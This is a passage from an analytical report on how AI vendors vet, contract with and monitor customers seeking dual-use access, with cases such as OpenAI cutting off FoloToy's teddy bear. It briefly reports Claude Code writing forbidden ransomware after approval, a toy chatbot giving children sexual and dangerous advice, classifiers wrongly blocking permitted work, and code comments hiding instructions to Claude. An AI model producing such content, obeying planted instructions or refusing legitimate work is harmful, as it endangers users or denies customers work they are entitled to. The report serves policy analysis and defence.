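AppSec Santa, a security research site with a single author, applied to Anthropic for approval in May 2026 after Claude Code refused to discuss a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The author had asked it to explain part of the worm, which searched victims' machines for AI coding tools, including Claude Code. Anthropic promised a decision within two business days and approved the application in three hours and 27 minutes. Claude Code then answered the same question.

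The author had cited published research on the worm, which a reviewer could find without relying on the applicant. Dishonest applicants can also learn what to write from accounts like this, though they would have to produce public research of their own.

A fast approval can also mean that the reviewer did not check carefully. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes getting into the same programme after a few days. Helton thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" and reports that Claude Code wrote ransomware after the approval, although Anthropic's terms still prohibited it. If that is right, the safeguard meant to limit the damage from a mistaken approval failed in this case.

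A security researcher had a worse experience with OpenAI, according to the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher passed the identity check, but then got a message that OpenAI either could not verify them or considered the account ineligible. They could not tell which reason applied. OpenAI's support staff said that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The website nevertheless told the researcher to try again, which they did four or five times without success.

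A colleague on the same team had gained access after trying several devices, and Anthropic had already approved the researcher for its own programme. The researcher blamed a software fault, possibly caused by their having first applied as an organisation by mistake.

A fault of this kind has the same effect on an honest applicant as a reviewer's wrong decision. Appeals would also help the vendor, because each successful one reveals a false refusal it would otherwise have missed. The vendor should ask for new evidence that it can check, so that applicants don't just fill in the same form again.

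Anthropic (2026) tells approved members that its classifiers may still block permitted work, and gives them a form to report these blocks so that its staff can review them.

### Who gets refused by mistake

If the overall false-refusal rate is 5%, the rate for some groups may be much higher. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,900 honest applicants work alone or in very small firms. If reviewers refuse about 23% of these applicants (228 people) and 3% of the other 8,900 (267 people), the total is still 495, or 5%. But an applicant in the smaller group is almost eight times as likely to be refused.

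Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published refusal rates by group, but their rules suggest who is at a disadvantage. Individuals generally can't get beyond the lowest cybersecurity tier at either company, however good their evidence is. AppSec Santa's quick approval shows that a person working alone can be approved, but it had a public website and a record of published work. A consultant whose clients insist on secrecy might be just as skilled but have no public work to show.

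Anthropic also offers a plan for scientists, separate from its programme for dual-use biology. Anthropic says applicants must lead research at an academic or non-profit institution. Someone doing the same research at a three-person biotechnology company does not qualify, though any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 of credits per project. Anthropic assesses these credit applications for biosecurity risks, and its decisions are final.

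A foreign hospital's security team may have the same need as an American one and still be refused, because Anthropic takes account of local laws. The company says it is working with the US government to make more organisations, including those outside the United States, eligible for its highest cybersecurity tier.

This difference in treatment is reasonable when a government could seize the access, but harder to justify when reviewers have less information about a group. In that case, the vendor should accept other evidence, such as a call to a client or university supervisor, before refusing.

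Automated safeguards could produce the same inequality. Anthropic says it is adding "account trust signals" to the safeguards on its Opus models so that they block fewer legitimate requests. If those signals include a long history of harmless use, new customers will benefit least. A vendor could check for this by comparing how often it wrongly blocks new and established customers who send similar requests.

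### Whether refused customers go elsewhere

Critics of screening argue that a refused customer can use another vendor's model, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Where this is true, it reduces H, because a refusal prevents only the harm that the customer couldn't do by other means.

Suppose the ransomware criminals in the earlier table could do 90% of the damage with another model. A correct refusal then prevents $5,000 of harm instead of $50,000, and the cheapest policy is to approve everyone and rely on monitoring. Honest applicants could use the other model too, so a false refusal might cost them only $200. Even then, approving everyone would cost slightly less than moderate review, because reviewers' time would cost the same as before.

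For ordinary work, the misuse cases from 2026 support the critics. ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. Anthropic's ban came too late to affect the surveillance platform in Mali, which ran on a different model. Many models can write posts or build a database, and a vendor's refusal achieves little unless it comes before the work is finished.

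Refusing someone can make matters worse if they move to a model that nobody monitors. Because the same user came back to ChatGPT, OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had continued.

The block on biology exam questions also prevented very little, because the answers were in textbooks and Opus 4.8 gave them freely. Such a block can be justified only as a safety margin, in case the classifier can't tell a harmless question from part of a dangerous project.

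Refusing a customer achieves more when the best alternative is clearly weaker. Zhipu could still turn to other models after it gave up on Fable, but it did not get the cybersecurity skills it had wanted most. Anthropic said in June and August that its newest models could give attackers help they could not find elsewhere. This is the company's own assessment and will become outdated as other models improve, but if it was right at the time, people whom Anthropic refused could not get the same help from another vendor.

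Even a temporary advantage can be useful in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public in June with its cyber safeguards in place. During those two months, the defenders could look for flaws with a model that most attackers could not use. Delay helps less against an attacker that can wait and needs to succeed only once, as may be true of a state weapons programme.

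Moving to another model can also take the attacker time and money. Another vendor may run its own checks, and running an open-weight model requires suitable computers and the skill to set it up. These obstacles would put off some petty criminals, but not a government. They can also be very small. The hidden platform for life scientists switched models for its users, so they did not have to look for an alternative themselves.

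Honest customers also go elsewhere. The researcher whom OpenAI turned away already used Claude, so the refusal made no one safer. It also lost OpenAI a sale, since the researcher wrote that the lack of cyber access was the only reason for not switching to a more expensive OpenAI plan.

A vendor can estimate the effect of displacement before each release. It could give the same dangerous tasks to its own model and to the best models available without approval, and count how many each completes. If the results are close, strict screening is hard to justify. If its own model does much better, the vendor should screen carefully and repeat the comparison when a strong competitor appears.

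### Limited access instead of refusal

A vendor can often give partial access to an applicant it has doubts about. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme does this through its tiers. An organisation fills in one application and, according to the October 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic places it at the highest tier its information supports. A reviewer who is not convinced that a firm needs to write exploits can still let it analyse malware.

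Whether limited access is better than refusal depends on what it adds to the products that anyone can use. Of the 565 applicants whom the moderate reviewers refused, 495 were honest and 70 were dishonest. If limited access reduced each honest applicant's loss from $2,000 to $500, the honest applicants would together gain about $740,000. If it also let each dishonest applicant do a tenth of the harm possible with full access, they would do $350,000 of harm with ransomware, and limited access would be worthwhile. With biological weapons they would do $7 million of harm, and refusal would be better.

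The fallback from Fable to Opus largely avoids this problem because the public can already use Opus, so an attacker gains nothing new. A student still gets an answer, along with a notice of which model wrote it. Helton's error message similarly suggested that a user who kept getting refusals try an older Claude model.

A fallback has to work reliably, though. In the test with exam questions, the blocked requests produced an error in Claude Code instead of an answer from Opus. If several AI agents are working together, one such error can stop the whole job. Customers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, blocked requests are in practice refused.

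The vendor can also grant provisional access, approving an applicant for less sensitive work and then expanding that access after seeing how they use the model. This approach suits a new security firm that has no accreditation but can show its clients' consent for each test.

A patient criminal could behave well during the trial period, so good behaviour should count for less than a confirmed client. The trial would also have to exclude any subject where a few answers could do serious damage, including much of the biology researchers most want. For that work, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of researchers from various life-science organisations and to expand the group as its safeguards improved.

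## Limiting the customer to the approved use

After approving a use, the vendor has to keep the customer within it. A contract can hold the customer responsible for going beyond the approved use, and technical limits can block some of the requests that do. OpenAI and Anthropic use both contracts and technical limits.

### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

Companies that join OpenAI's cybersecurity programme accept an addendum to their ordinary services agreement. In August 2026, when OpenAI still called the programme Trusted Access for Cyber, the addendum had six clauses plus extra terms for government work. OpenAI has since renamed the application form "Request Daybreak Access". Its guides from late 2026 keep the addendum's main restrictions and are stricter about work for clients.

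The company breaches the warranty that opens the addendum if the form contains even an honest mistake. The employee who signs the form promises only that the answers are correct and complete to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. If a manager checks the files, wrongly concludes that every client has given written consent, and signs a form that says so, the company is in breach even though the manager has probably kept their own promise.

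The company must also report changes, but it's unclear which ones. One sentence requires it to report "material changes" to its answers, while the next makes it a material breach not to report a change to "any information" on the form, which taken literally includes a phone number. OpenAI is unlikely to end a contract over a phone number, but a customer can't tell which changes it may leave out. A vendor could avoid the problem by listing the changes that matter, such as new owners, new kinds of target or work for outside clients.

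OpenAI defines approved uses broadly, as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" pursued by the customer's own staff, and doesn't refer to what the customer wrote on its form. Anthropic's approval of Fintable is narrower, because it covers only the use cases Fintable described. If a firm tells OpenAI that it analyses malware and later starts testing its own network for weaknesses, the new work fits OpenAI's definition, so the firm breaches the addendum only if it doesn't report the change. The declaration therefore restricts an OpenAI customer mainly through the warranty and the duty to update.

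A separate clause prohibits "cyber abuse", which includes unauthorised access, credential theft and denial-of-service attacks. It allows malware analysis and authorised testing if the work does not enable real harm. Under OpenAI's current overview, dual-use work is abuse if the customer acts with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond its authorisation. OpenAI can check who gave permission and for which systems, so it can often enforce this rule without establishing a motive.

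The approval applies to particular credentials: the company's organisation ID, its API keys and the IDs of specific users. Only staff who need the access may have it. The company is responsible for everything anyone does with these credentials. It may not share them, or sell access to the model's capabilities, without OpenAI's written consent. It must also tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects that somebody has used the access for an unapproved purpose. For example, a manager who finds that a colleague has used the model to probe a former employer's website must report it.

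The addendum gives OpenAI much more freedom to suspend access than its standard terms do. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer for breaking the rules, or when the law or a security emergency requires it. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice, and a customer in material breach generally has 30 days to fix it before OpenAI can terminate the agreement. The addendum lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can end the special access, demand more documents or add conditions without first showing a breach.

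The last clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Part of this is already in the standard agreement, which makes customers cover what OpenAI owes third parties when a violation leads to a claim, and exempts indemnities from its cap on liability. That cap is the amount the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. The addendum also removes the cap for OpenAI's own losses.

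Suppose a firm that paid OpenAI $20,000 last year gave a false answer on its form, and OpenAI then spent $300,000 investigating the consequences. Under the standard terms, OpenAI could recover at most $20,000 unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under the addendum, it could claim the full $300,000 without proving either, but it would still have to show that the false answer caused the loss.

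A government body does not have to accept the indemnity if the law prevents it from doing so. But the approved use is narrower for government access. Agencies and their contractors may use their access only to support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated. For example, a contractor could use it to defend a ministry's network, but not for the general security of its own offices.

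### Acting without proof of intent

If a testing firm's account starts probing a hospital that is not one of its known clients, the firm could offer several explanations. The addendum gives OpenAI a response to each.

| The firm's explanation | What OpenAI can do under the addendum |
|---|---|
| The hospital agreed by phone | Ask for written proof and suspend access until it arrives |
| The firm began taking hospital clients last month | Treat the unreported change as a breach |
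| The firm made a mistake on the form | Rely on the warranty, which covers mistakes |
| A friend at another company borrowed the key | Rely on the ban on sharing credentials |
| Somebody stole the key | Suspend the key, and ask when the firm first suspected the theft |

OpenAI does not have to show in any of these cases that the firm meant harm. The power to demand documents is probably the most useful, because the firm then has to show that the hospital agreed.

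The same powers can hurt an honest firm. If the only person at the hospital who can confirm the test is on holiday, the firm may lose access in the middle of a job, and the addendum provides for neither a warning nor an appeal. OpenAI also has to notice the hospital before it can act, and by then the firm may have finished.

### Limiting who can use the access

Technical limits can apply before a request reaches the model. According to OpenAI's guide for businesses, the Daybreak controls are off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to turn them on for specific staff or for a specific API project, a separate area with its own keys. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, staff who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on a switch themselves. A developer is therefore unlikely to use the relaxed safeguards by accident.

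Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a similar system. An administrator attaches the approved access to a workspace, a separate area within the company's account, and the access covers only that workspace's traffic. The company can keep its security team in one workspace and its customer chatbot in another. Smaller companies on Anthropic's Team plan can't divide access, so every user on the account gets the approved access. Anthropic tells these companies not to serve customers from such an account until Anthropic has approved the service.

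Anthropic also enforces its limits on user numbers automatically. Every administrator takes up a seat, even one who does no testing. A company with 73 testers and three such administrators has 76 users for its 75 Red Team seats, and all of its workspaces lose the cyber access until it removes someone. The company may add only people from the team it named in its application, but Anthropic cannot check this by counting seats.

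Stronger login security makes it harder for an outsider to use an approved account. Biometric Update reported that individual Daybreak members had to start using physical passkeys by 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's later troubleshooting guide lists 1 October as the deadline for existing members. Members who turn off the required security settings can lose their approval. They then have to verify their identity again and go through another review, which may not restore their approval.

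Anthropic is phasing out API keys in its cyber programme. Red Team and Specialized workspaces in its Console must have keys disabled. Workspaces with Defense Access can use keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends that the customer's software instead identify itself and receive short-lived credentials, which reduces the damage a thief can do.

### Limiting what the access can do

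By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. This controls where requests come from, but not which systems the customer attacks. Limiting the targets would match the approved use more closely.

Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that they have outbound network controls, which can restrict the outside systems their computers contact. Wharfe Testing, the fictional five-person firm in Leeds, could set its testing machines to reach only the addresses a client has agreed to. This would guard well against a careless tester. But Wharfe would run the controls itself, so Anthropic would still depend on the firm's word.

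Volume limits are easier for the vendor to run. The limits on Anthropic's Mythos models depend on the customer's subscription, and many subscribers who reach them can pay to continue, so these limits don't restrict customers to their declared use. A vendor could set a separate cap based on the declaration. If Wharfe tests 15 clients a year and each test takes about 2,000 requests, it needs about 30,000 requests a year. A cap of 5,000 a month would leave room for two tests in the same month.

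An account probing hundreds of networks would soon reach that cap, but one breaking into a single former business partner's network would not. A customer could also spread its work over several accounts, although OpenAI's standard agreement forbids customers from bypassing its usage limits.

The vendor can also offer a restricted tool. OpenAI's Daybreak plugin for Codex includes one that scans code, investigates what it finds and prepares patches for a person to review. A company that only wants patches can use this tool and doesn't need to ask the model for attacks.

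For customers who do need to direct the model, the vendor adjusts its safety classifiers for some activities only. Fintable's approval, for example, left in place Anthropic's block on command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to control machines they have taken over. Anthropic's cyber approvals also leave its biology safeguards unchanged. At OpenAI, automated systems can still block, slow or reroute an approved user's request, and the model itself can still refuse it.

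### When the written and technical limits differ

A written limit can depend on facts unavailable to a classifier, such as who owns a server. Anthropic's email restricts Fintable to the use cases the company described, but the technical change unblocks penetration testing as a category. If a Fintable employee asked Claude to test another company's server, the request could look just like one to test Fintable's own, so the classifier might allow it even though it violated the terms.

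| | The model does the work | The vendor's safeguards block the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The terms allow it** | A tester checks a client's website with consent | A tester cannot confirm a flaw because a classifier mistakes the work for an attack |
| **The terms forbid it** | A tester checks a stranger's website | A user asks for ransomware and gets nothing |

Helton's account of getting prohibited help after approval suggests that safeguards can also fail on work that the vendor means to block for everyone.

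An administrator who turns on Daybreak for the wrong API project may also give a customer-facing product the relaxed safeguards. OpenAI warns that enabling a project does not make such use acceptable. The vendor can make mistakes too. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals after correcting a fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked them to apply again.

A customer shouldn't treat a successful request as permission, or a block as proof that it has broken the rules. The vendor can send test requests from an account with the same settings as an approved customer's to find permitted work that is blocked and prohibited work that gets through. The vendor should rely on technical limits for work that no customer may do, and on the contract for conditions such as a client's consent, which it can check only by asking.

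### When the customer serves clients

The approved use is harder to define when a customer uses the model to serve its own clients, because the purpose is then partly the clients'. OpenAI's standard agreement lets customers build products for end users, but its Daybreak rules forbid them from doing so with the relaxed access. Anthropic's cyber programme requires separate approval for three classes of services and products.

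| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the model instructions | The firm's staff | The firm, through its software | Often the client |
| Who sees the raw output | The firm's staff | Nobody outside the firm | Often the client |
| Whose declaration the vendor relies on | The firm's, about its service | The firm's, about the product and its users | The firm's, which cannot cover everything that clients may ask |
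| Status in December 2026 | Accepting applications | Accepting applications for Defense Access, with data retention | Not yet available |

Suppose a hotel chain wants Wharfe to find flaws in its booking website. In a managed service, Wharfe's two testers give Claude its instructions, check the results and send the hotel a finished report. The hotel declares nothing to Anthropic. Anthropic relies on Wharfe to describe the service truthfully and to have the hotel's consent. If the logs show the testers probing a rival hotel, Anthropic can ask Wharfe about it, since only Wharfe's staff could have written the request.

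The definition of a managed service includes review by staff. If the testers forwarded Claude's answers unread, the hotel would see raw output and the work would no longer count as a managed service. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. The October version of Anthropic's guide also required applicants to accept a partner addendum and confirm six security commitments.

Wharfe could instead sell the hotel a scanner. The hotel connects its source code and presses a button. Wharfe's software then sends Claude fixed instructions and turns the answer into a table that lists each flaw's location, severity and suggested fix. This is a constrained product, because the hotel can't direct the model or read its reply directly. But the hotel chooses which code to submit, so Wharfe's declaration now has to cover who will use the scanner as well as how it works.

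A dishonest subscriber could submit code stolen from a competitor, and Wharfe's statement that clients scan their own code would then be wrong without Wharfe knowing. The firm should therefore make subscribers prove that they control the code, for example by connecting it from an administrator's account. A subscriber might also hide instructions to Claude in the code's comments. If Claude followed them, the table's fixed columns would limit how much the subscriber got back.

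In October, Anthropic did not yet accept full applications for any product. It now accepts them for constrained products that do defensive work, but only at the Defense Access level. Wharfe therefore could not build exploit writing into the scanner, even though its own testers may write exploits if Wharfe has Red Team Access.

If Wharfe adds a chat box so that hotel staff can ask Claude about the flaws, the scanner becomes an unconstrained product. A button marked "explain this flaw" would have the same effect if it displayed Claude's reply as written, even though hotel staff type nothing. With the chat box, every employee's purpose matters, because Wharfe could truthfully declare that it helps hotels repair their websites while one subscriber asks how to break into a rival's website.

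To rely on declarations here, Anthropic would also need subscribers to make them, and Wharfe or Anthropic would have to check them. Until Anthropic opens applications for this class, Wharfe could offer the chat box only from a workspace without cyber access, where Claude's ordinary safeguards apply. If Wharfe served clients through the approved workspace, Anthropic could remove it from the programme.

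OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported in June 2026 that partners could use OpenAI's technology in their security products and services while keeping direct access to the model to themselves. OpenAI announced the expansion in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Partners can offer products that give clients "curated outputs" or managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. The form in OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* only registers interest in a future phase and does not guarantee access.

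OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak access may not cover Wharfe's test of the hotel. The August addendum allows a company's own staff to carry out authorised security testing, which could be read to include testing a client's website. But OpenAI's December guide for businesses excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use, and that describes most of what Wharfe does. Wharfe's staff could probably complete the job without hitting a technical limit, so Wharfe should ask OpenAI for a written answer on whether the work is allowed before it starts.

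## Detecting drift and acting on it

Suppose Tarn Tutors, a fictional company, uses an AI model to mark practice essays for adults who are learning English. The vendor approved this, and for the first few months every request fits. A year later, the account's use may have drifted for any of four reasons:

- Tarn's business changes. It wins a contract to mark an official test that decides who gets a visa.
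- It gains new end users. A school signs up, so 12-year-olds now use a service meant for adults.
- The model gains new abilities. The vendor releases a version that can search the web, and the marking tool starts looking up learners online to check whether they wrote their own essays.
- Somebody switches on purpose. The owner marks real essays for three months to build up a good record, then uses the account to forge documents for visa applications.

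If the owner planned the forgery from the start, his declaration was false when he made it, so this is strictly misdescription. The vendor includes it under drift because the change looks the same in the account's records whenever he planned it, and the vendor may not be able to tell when that was.

Contracts that make customers report changes work best for new business and new users, because the customer knows about those. Tarn's staff may not realise that a better model has changed what their tool does, since they haven't touched the code. The vendor knows when it releases a model, so each release is a good time to ask customers whether their use has changed.

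The rules can also change when the customer's use has not. Anthropic updates its usage policy as its technology and the risks change, so a use it once allowed may later need new conditions. In 2022 OpenAI acknowledged that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on the subject.

### How banks check for a change of use

The last step in the FATF's standard for banks is continuing due diligence. The bank checks throughout the relationship that transactions fit what it knows about the customer, including, where necessary, the source of the money, according to *Recommendation 10* as published by CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean counterpart.

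The regulation in the eCFR likewise requires American banks to keep monitoring an account after drawing up the customer's risk profile. NCUA's *Customer Due Diligence Overview*, from the US regulator of credit unions, explains that the bank may need to understand what types of transaction the customer is likely to make, which helps it recognise suspicious ones. FinCEN's *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership Information* (2010) tells banks to check whether an account's actual use differs from its intended purpose and expected activity.

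For example, a florist might tell her bank that she expects to take about £20,000 a month, with a peak in February. If £90,000 in cash arrives every month, the bank should ask why. She may have bought three more shops, or she may be laundering money for somebody else.

An AI vendor can make similar comparisons:

| What a bank compares | What an AI vendor can compare |
|---|---|
| Number and size of payments | Number and length of requests |
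| Who pays and who receives | Which end users send requests, and which people or systems the requests mention |
| Countries involved | Connection locations and languages |
| Source of the money | Source of the data that the customer submits |
| Stated purpose of the account | Tasks that the model carries out |

Comparing a customer's activity with its declared use is harder for an AI vendor than for a bank in one way, because every payment has an amount, a date and a recipient, while a person or a model has to interpret a request. But a request often reveals more about its purpose than a payment does. The vendor can also be more open about its suspicions. An American bank that reports a customer to the authorities is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, whereas an AI vendor can usually ask the customer to explain the activity.

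### Turning the declaration into expected use

The vendor can follow the same procedure for every approved customer:

1. When it approves the use, it turns the declaration into expected activities and volumes.
2. It compares these with the account's actual use every month, and again after each major model release.
3. It asks the customer to explain any difference that matters.
4. It then amends the declaration, or narrows, suspends or ends the customer's access.

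The vendor should agree with the customer on the expected activities but keep its alarm thresholds secret. If Tarn's owner knew that 30,001 requests would trigger a review, he could stop at 30,000.

The next table shows what the vendor might find in Tarn's thirteenth month.

| Declared | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 practice essays a month | 15,000 to 30,000 conversations, fewer in August | 27,000 |
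| Essays by intermediate learners | Mostly 150 to 500 words | A third are under 60 words |
| Adults who study after work | Busiest from 6 pm to 10 pm | A new peak from 9 am to 3 pm, except in school holidays |
| No official tests | No candidate numbers or pass marks | None |

The volume is normal, so a vendor that watched only volume would notice nothing. The short texts, the daytime peak and the gap in the school holidays together suggest that children have started using the service. On their own, the short texts could come from adult beginners and the daytime peak from a college. The vendor can settle whether children are using it by asking Tarn if it has signed up any schools.

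The vendor needs different measures for a brand-monitoring customer, such as whether the customer selects posts by topic or by author. In each case the vendor should choose measures that would differ if the customer were doing something it hadn't declared. Growth is usually a poor measure, because honest businesses grow too.

### Analysing use without reading every conversation

Word counts and times of day don't show what people are writing about. Reading the conversations would, but there are 27,000 of them, and they may contain learners' names, medical histories or immigration problems.

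In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation in the sample, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small or might identify somebody.
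4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for staff to explore.

Staff would see what share of conversations concerned "marking English essays", without seeing anyone's essay. Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is accurate enough to detect a large new line of business, but a 6% error could easily hide a small one.

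Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network. Anthropic said at the time that it did not use Clio's results to punish users automatically, partly because of the risk of false positives.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since used methods of this kind to study their customers. Anthropic has published regular reports on the work people do with Claude since February 2025, and that September it included businesses that connect their own software to the model. The same month, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT in which automated classifiers sorted the messages without researchers reading them. These studies describe millions of people at once and do not compare any particular customer's use with what it declared.

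A vendor could adapt the method by running it separately on each approved customer's traffic and comparing the resulting groups with that customer's declared use. A group called "marking essays" would match Tarn's declaration, but Tarn would need to explain a new group called "answering parents' questions about a child".

Hiding small groups of conversations protects privacy, but it can also conceal misuse. Suppose Tarn's owner has begun to forge references for visa applicants, and these account for 135 of the month's 27,000 conversations. If the system hides every group with fewer than 200 conversations, the forgeries will not appear in the results. The vendor could lower the limit for customers with access to dangerous capabilities, provided it tells them in advance. None of this works under zero data retention unless the vendor analyses requests before discarding them.

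### How many conversations to check

The vendor can also check a random sample of conversations in full. The forgeries make up 0.5% of Tarn's traffic, so each conversation the vendor picks has a 99.5% chance of being something else. The chance that a sample of n conversations contains no forgery at all is

0.995ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6

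The vendor therefore needs 598 conversations. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick estimate of 600. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the account, so the vendor would need almost the same sample for a customer with ten times as much traffic.

The sample would contain about three forgeries on average, but they help only if the reviewer recognises at least one. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that individual outputs were difficult to classify reliably. Models have become much better at classification since, but an employer's reference letter can look the same whether or not the job exists. The next table shows how quickly the chance of catching a forgery falls.

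| Share of forgeries the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in a sample of 598 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 598 |
| Half | 78% | 1,197 |
| One in ten | 26% | 5,990 |

Reviewers also flag innocent conversations by mistake. If they do this for 2% of the innocent conversations, the sample will produce about 12 false alarms alongside the three real forgeries. A flag is therefore a reason to look further, and it would be unfair to suspend Tarn over a single one.

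A person reading one conversation a minute would need ten hours to read the sample. Checking 1,000 customers a month this way would take about 60 full-time staff, so in practice a model has to do the first reading and pass the doubtful cases to people.

A clean sample doesn't rule out rare misuse. If the vendor checks 598 conversations and correctly finds that all of them are within the approved use, it can be fairly confident that less than 0.5% of the traffic is outside it. But in an account with 100,000 conversations, almost 500 could still be outside the approved use. If only one conversation were dangerous, the sample would have a 0.6% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect gradual changes in a customer's business, but a subject in which one answer could do serious damage needs a classifier that checks every request.

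### When each piece looks harmless

The reviewer may miss a forgery because no single conversation contains all of it. Tarn's owner could ask the model on Monday to correct an employer's letter confirming somebody's salary, on Tuesday to translate a bank statement, and on Wednesday to make a landlord's letter more formal. An English teacher might ask for all three. But if the documents concern the same applicant, they make up most of a visa application, and if 40 applicants all work for the same employer, somebody is probably forging them in bulk.

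The Chinese espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 also relied on small tasks that each looked legitimate. A vendor that reviews sampled conversations one at a time will keep missing this kind of misuse, however many it samples.

The vendor can instead sample whole sets of related requests by picking an end user, a project or a name at random, gathering everything connected with it over several weeks, and asking what the work as a whole is for. This takes longer and intrudes more on privacy, so it makes sense to start with accounts where something else already looks odd. It also fails if the account owner spreads the work over several vendors, since each vendor sees only some of the requests.

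### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In two well-documented cases from 2025, a large vendor withdrew services over a customer's use. Outsiders found the problem both times.

Microsoft sells cloud storage, translation and other AI services to Israel's defence ministry. In February 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, according to The New Arab, and some Microsoft employees protested. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people.

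On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

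Microsoft did not read the customer's data in either review. Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the second relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Information in these records about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

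Microsoft presumably already had many of these records in May. The main difference in August was that it had a precise allegation to check. A vendor can't tell from records of how much storage a customer buys, and where, that the files are intercepted phone calls, but it can use those records to confirm a report that they are. The records could also have led Microsoft to ask questions earlier if it had written down how much storage it expected the unit to need and for what.

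The response came too late to secure the data. Within days of The Guardian's report, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The Guardian reported this later, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

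It isn't clear that this was drift. Microsoft has not published what the ministry said it would do with the services, so the ministry may have changed its use, misdescribed it or never had to describe it. Microsoft's later reforms do address drift. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts and will review how its policies apply when the scope of the work changes or events intervene. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel, which seems worthwhile because the engineers who work with a customer may notice a change long before it shows up in the accounts.

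### OpenAI and the talking teddy bear

The second case involved Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys and talked to them for its report *Trouble in Toyland*, published on 13 November 2025. Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches.

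The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy suspended sales of all its products, according to Futurism. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company acted because FoloToy had violated its policies against exploiting, endangering or sexualising children (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI monitors all developers for such violations, but PIRG found this one by buying the toy and asking it questions.

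Again, there is no sign that the customer's use had changed. FoloToy was openly selling a talking toy, and OpenAI let several other toymakers use its models. The product behaved unacceptably while serving an acceptable purpose, so checking whether its answers were suitable for children would have been more useful than comparing the traffic with the declared purpose.

FoloToy put Kumma back on sale later in November after about a week of testing and changes. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's web portal then listed two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models owners could choose, but neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed that access had been restored. AFP (2025) reported that the bear was running on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

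In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have, or it may have opened another account. PIRG showed that opening one would have been easy. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's testers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for children. On three of the platforms, the testers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear in less than 15 minutes each.

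An account ban needs to be paired with a check on new accounts, such as comparing their owners and payment details with those of banned accounts. A ban also blocks access to only one vendor's models. Landymore notes that some of Kumma's worst safety advice, including where to find knives and how to light matches, came in tests with a model that OpenAI could not switch off, made by the French company Mistral.

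### Asking first or suspending first

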